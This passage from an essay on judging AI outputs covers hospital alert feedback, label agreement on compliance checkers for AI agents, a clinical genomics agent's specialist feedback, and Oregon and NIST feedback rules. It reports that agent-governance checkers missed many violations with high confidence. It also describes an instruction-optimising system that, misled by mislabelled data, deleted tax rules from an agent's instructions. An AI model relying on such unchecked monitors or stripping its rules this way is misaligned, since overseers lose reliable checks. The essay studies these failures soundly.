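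Ranking the rules by number of comments did worse than a random order, which would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. The text of the comments was much more informative. The word list did almost as well as the classifier and took far less work. The hospital group now emails all the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the rules, with the cranky ones highlighted.

Volunteered feedback is good for finding broken rules, but it doesn't measure how often alerts are wrong. A rule counted as broken if a single alert had contradicted its stated logic, so the 62 broken rules could have produced many false alerts or few. Repairing one of them, which warned about low potassium in patients on the heart drug digoxin, cut its alerts from 977 a week to 474. That suggests about half had been false, but the hospital learned this by counting alerts, not comments. The reviewers also didn't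 examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and they describe their total as a lower bound.

Nobody can comment on an alert that never appeared. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. A chatbot's operator has the same problem when an answer lacks a warning it should have had, since the user doesn't know the warning is missing.

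### Compliance labels before and after written conditions

Experts can disagree because the standard is vague. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that checks an AI agent's output against a long list of rules. For each rule, it answers "yes" (the output complies), "no" (it doesn't) or "not applicable". A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, drafted the labels for one of the paper's tests. To check them, three of the paper's authors labelled 75 of the items themselves. The items came from the EU's AI Act, its data protection regulation and a US rule on brokers' duties. The annotators saw the question and the agent's output, but not the drafted label, one another's answers or the conditions under which each duty applies.

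Any two annotators gave the same answer on 65% to 73% of the items (kappa 0.49 to 0.60). When Pitis and colleagues merged "no" with "not applicable", agreement rose to between 88% and 92%. The annotators mostly agreed on whether an output did what a rule describes. They disagreed more often on whether an output that didn't had broken the rule or the rule didn't apply. This distinction matters for output governance because an output that breaks a rule should be held back, while one the rule doesn't apply to can go out.

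The three annotators disagreed with each other or with the drafted label on 38 of the 75 items. On three of these, all the annotators agreed that the draft was wrong. They labelled the other 35 again, using written conditions that stated when each duty applies and what it requires. The published agreement rates imply that each pair of annotators had agreed on only 9 to 15 of those 35 in the first round. In the second round, kappa was 0.73, 0.74 and 0.91 for the three pairs, so the written conditions seem to have resolved most of the disagreement.

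The conditions resolved less of the disagreement between the annotators and the drafted labels, where kappa was 0.57 to 0.61, even though the model had used the same conditions to draft them. After the second round, all three annotators rejected the draft label on 5 of the 75 items, and two of the three rejected it on another 4. If the majority was right, 12% of the drafted labels were wrong, with a margin of error from 6% to 21%. Some of the gain in agreement may have come from the annotators looking at the items twice. A fairer test would have had another group relabel the items without the conditions. Agreement on how to apply the conditions also doesn't show that the conditions state the law correctly.

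The errors matter because models learn them. In a second audit, Pitis and colleagues checked 75 items from their training data and found nine on which all three annotators disagreed with the original label. One annotator reviewed those nine again and judged the original label wrong each time. A checker trained on the original labels repeated all nine errors.

Sending doubtful outputs to an expert may not catch such errors. Pitis and colleagues tested their checkers on 50 real telephone calls about insurance benefits, and the fine-tuned versions passed 19% to 26% of the violations, mostly with high confidence. On its own, a checker flagged at least one violation in 84.7% of the calls that contained any. Having people review the 30% of calls with the most uncertain verdicts would have raised this only to 87.4%.

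Expert labels can also go wrong after the expert has given them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to make it agree more closely with human contract reviewers. A fault in the data pipeline recorded some contracts as compliant although the reviewers' comments described violations. The agent correctly flagged one such contract for lacking mandatory tax clauses, but the system treated this as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Only the reviewer's written reasons in the record showed what had happened, which is a good argument for asking for reasons along with labels.

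A review form should also name the standard the expert is meant to apply. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, the separate policy and evidence scores differed for 51% of the outputs. If two experts are asked only whether such an output is "appropriate", they could give opposite answers that are both correct, because one judged it against policy and the other against evidence.

### Eleven geneticists and 96 feedback forms

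Professionals will label most outputs if someone organises the review. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 specialists a month's use of ClinGeX, which helps interpret patients' genetic variants. The specialists submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, or 86.5%, with coverage ranging from 66.7% to 100% between specialists. Zheng and colleagues call the overall figure a lower bound because one form covered a whole analysis, which could take several conversations. In the products described earlier, users rated between 2% and 17% of conversations.

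The specialists adopted ClinGeX's conclusion fully in 70 analyses, partly in 21 and not at all in 5. High coverage limits how much the missing forms could change these figures. If each form stood for one conversation, the specialists would have fully adopted the conclusion in 63% to 77% of all 111 conversations, depending on the 15 without a form.

The researchers had to recruit each specialist, obtain consent and build a platform that linked forms to conversations. Every form had seven compulsory questions, including how hard the analysis was and how much time ClinGeX had saved. Someone with a professional interest in the tool can manage nine forms a month, but members of the public would be unlikely to complete one after every question to a chatbot. The researchers also knew who the specialists were. Six of the 11 worked at a hospital whose staff had helped write the paper, and they may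 have been lenient as a result.

The specialists chose which work to bring to ClinGeX. Each prepared reports on more than 500 cases a year, so together they would have handled over 450 in a month, several times the number of conversations. If they used the tool where they expected it to help, the adoption rate would overstate how well it does on the rest of their work.

More important, nobody checked whether the conclusions were right. Adoption shows only that a specialist agreed, and the specialist may have been persuaded by the analysis being judged. A yes-or-no answer also hides partial faults. In one case, a specialist fully adopted the conclusion but only four of the five pieces of evidence ClinGeX recommended for it.

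Zheng and colleagues checked correctness in a separate experiment with 45 other professionals and 135 cases. Before the analysis, panels of three experts wrote the reference answers and rules for how far an answer could depart from them. The panels judged free-text and borderline answers without knowing whether the reader had used ClinGeX, another AI system or neither. Depending on the type of case, between 51% and 64% of the readers' answers met the standard with ClinGeX, compared with 22% to 31% without AI. These figures show how large the gap can be between a professional's final answer and an adjudicated one. They don't show that the 11 specialists adopted wrong conclusions, because the standard was strict (in one type of case, a single missing criterion was enough to fail) and these readers were on the whole less senior than the specialists.

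### What Oregon and NIST ask for

Governments have begun to include user feedback in their rules for AI. Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible use of AI, says that systems the state builds or configures should "measure user satisfaction on each use". It recommends thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, shown prominently enough to get a reasonably high response rate. A user who presses thumbs-down can mark the answer as wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other, describe the fault and leave an email address. A person must regularly review the feedback and sort it by severity. In higher-risk uses, people must be able to escalate a problem to a human.

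Oregon's approach is a sensible way to find faults, and the free text may be the most useful part, judging by the hospital comments. But users can choose "wrong" only after pressing thumbs-down, so Oregon separates satisfaction from correctness only among complaints. The policy has no provision for agencies to check a random sample of answers, and no category for answers that were too cautious or too confident.

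Oregon links its policy to four items in the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. GOVERN 5.1 covers collecting feedback from outside the organisation, and GOVERN 5.2 covers regularly building "adjudicated feedback" into the system. MANAGE 4.1 covers monitoring plans that include users' input and a way to appeal or override decisions, and MANAGE 4.2 covers continual improvement.

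The word "adjudicated" matters because it implies that someone decides whether a complaint is justified before the system changes. NIST treats correctness separately, under MEASURE 2.5, where it asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable. An agency that followed only the four items in Oregon's list could handle complaints very well and still not know how often its chatbot is right.

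### Where experts fall short

Experts who trained on the same textbooks can make the same mistakes, and adding more of them won't reveal those mistakes. Professional interests can also bias a whole panel. Kahan, Park and colleagues (1996) found in *Variations by Specialty in Physician Ratings of the Appropriateness and Necessity of Indications for Procedures* that doctors who perform a procedure rate it as appropriate more often than other doctors do. The usual remedy is to mix specialties. For AI outputs, the equivalent would be to include people who neither built the system nor depend on it. When the right answer later becomes known, for example through a court ruling or a laboratory result, the operator can compare it with the experts' earlier labels.

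Reviewers will still disagree on some cases after they have all understood the question. Labeling these cases by majority vote makes the label look more certain than it is, and a model trained on it will learn a firm answer to an open question. The RAND/UCLA category of "uncertain" avoids this. An operator that adopted it would report the shares of audited cases rated appropriate, inappropriate and uncertain, and would have reason to worry if the uncertain share was large.

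Reviewing is also slow. If three reviewers each spent five minutes on each of 400 answers, an audit would take 100 hours. Calling in the third reviewer only when the first two disagree would save about a fifth of that time if the two agreed two times in three, as the compliance annotators did in their first round. But the third reviewer would then have no chance to catch a mistake that the first two shared. In specialised fields, five minutes is far too little. The professionals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment reported a median of 60 minutes for each genetic variant when they worked without AI. At that rate, one reviewer would need 400 hours to review 400 cases.

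Even with unlimited time, a reviewer can't learn from the record what only the user knows. A doctor who overrides an alert may have spoken to the patient an hour earlier, and a reviewer reading the chart later may find no record of the conversation. Chatbot transcripts usually contain even less information than charts. In the tenant's case, the operator could ask her whether she has signed anything since the lease, and request a copy if she has, instead of asking whether the reply was appropriate. The reviewer could then label whether the reply was correct, as well as whether it fit the evidence.
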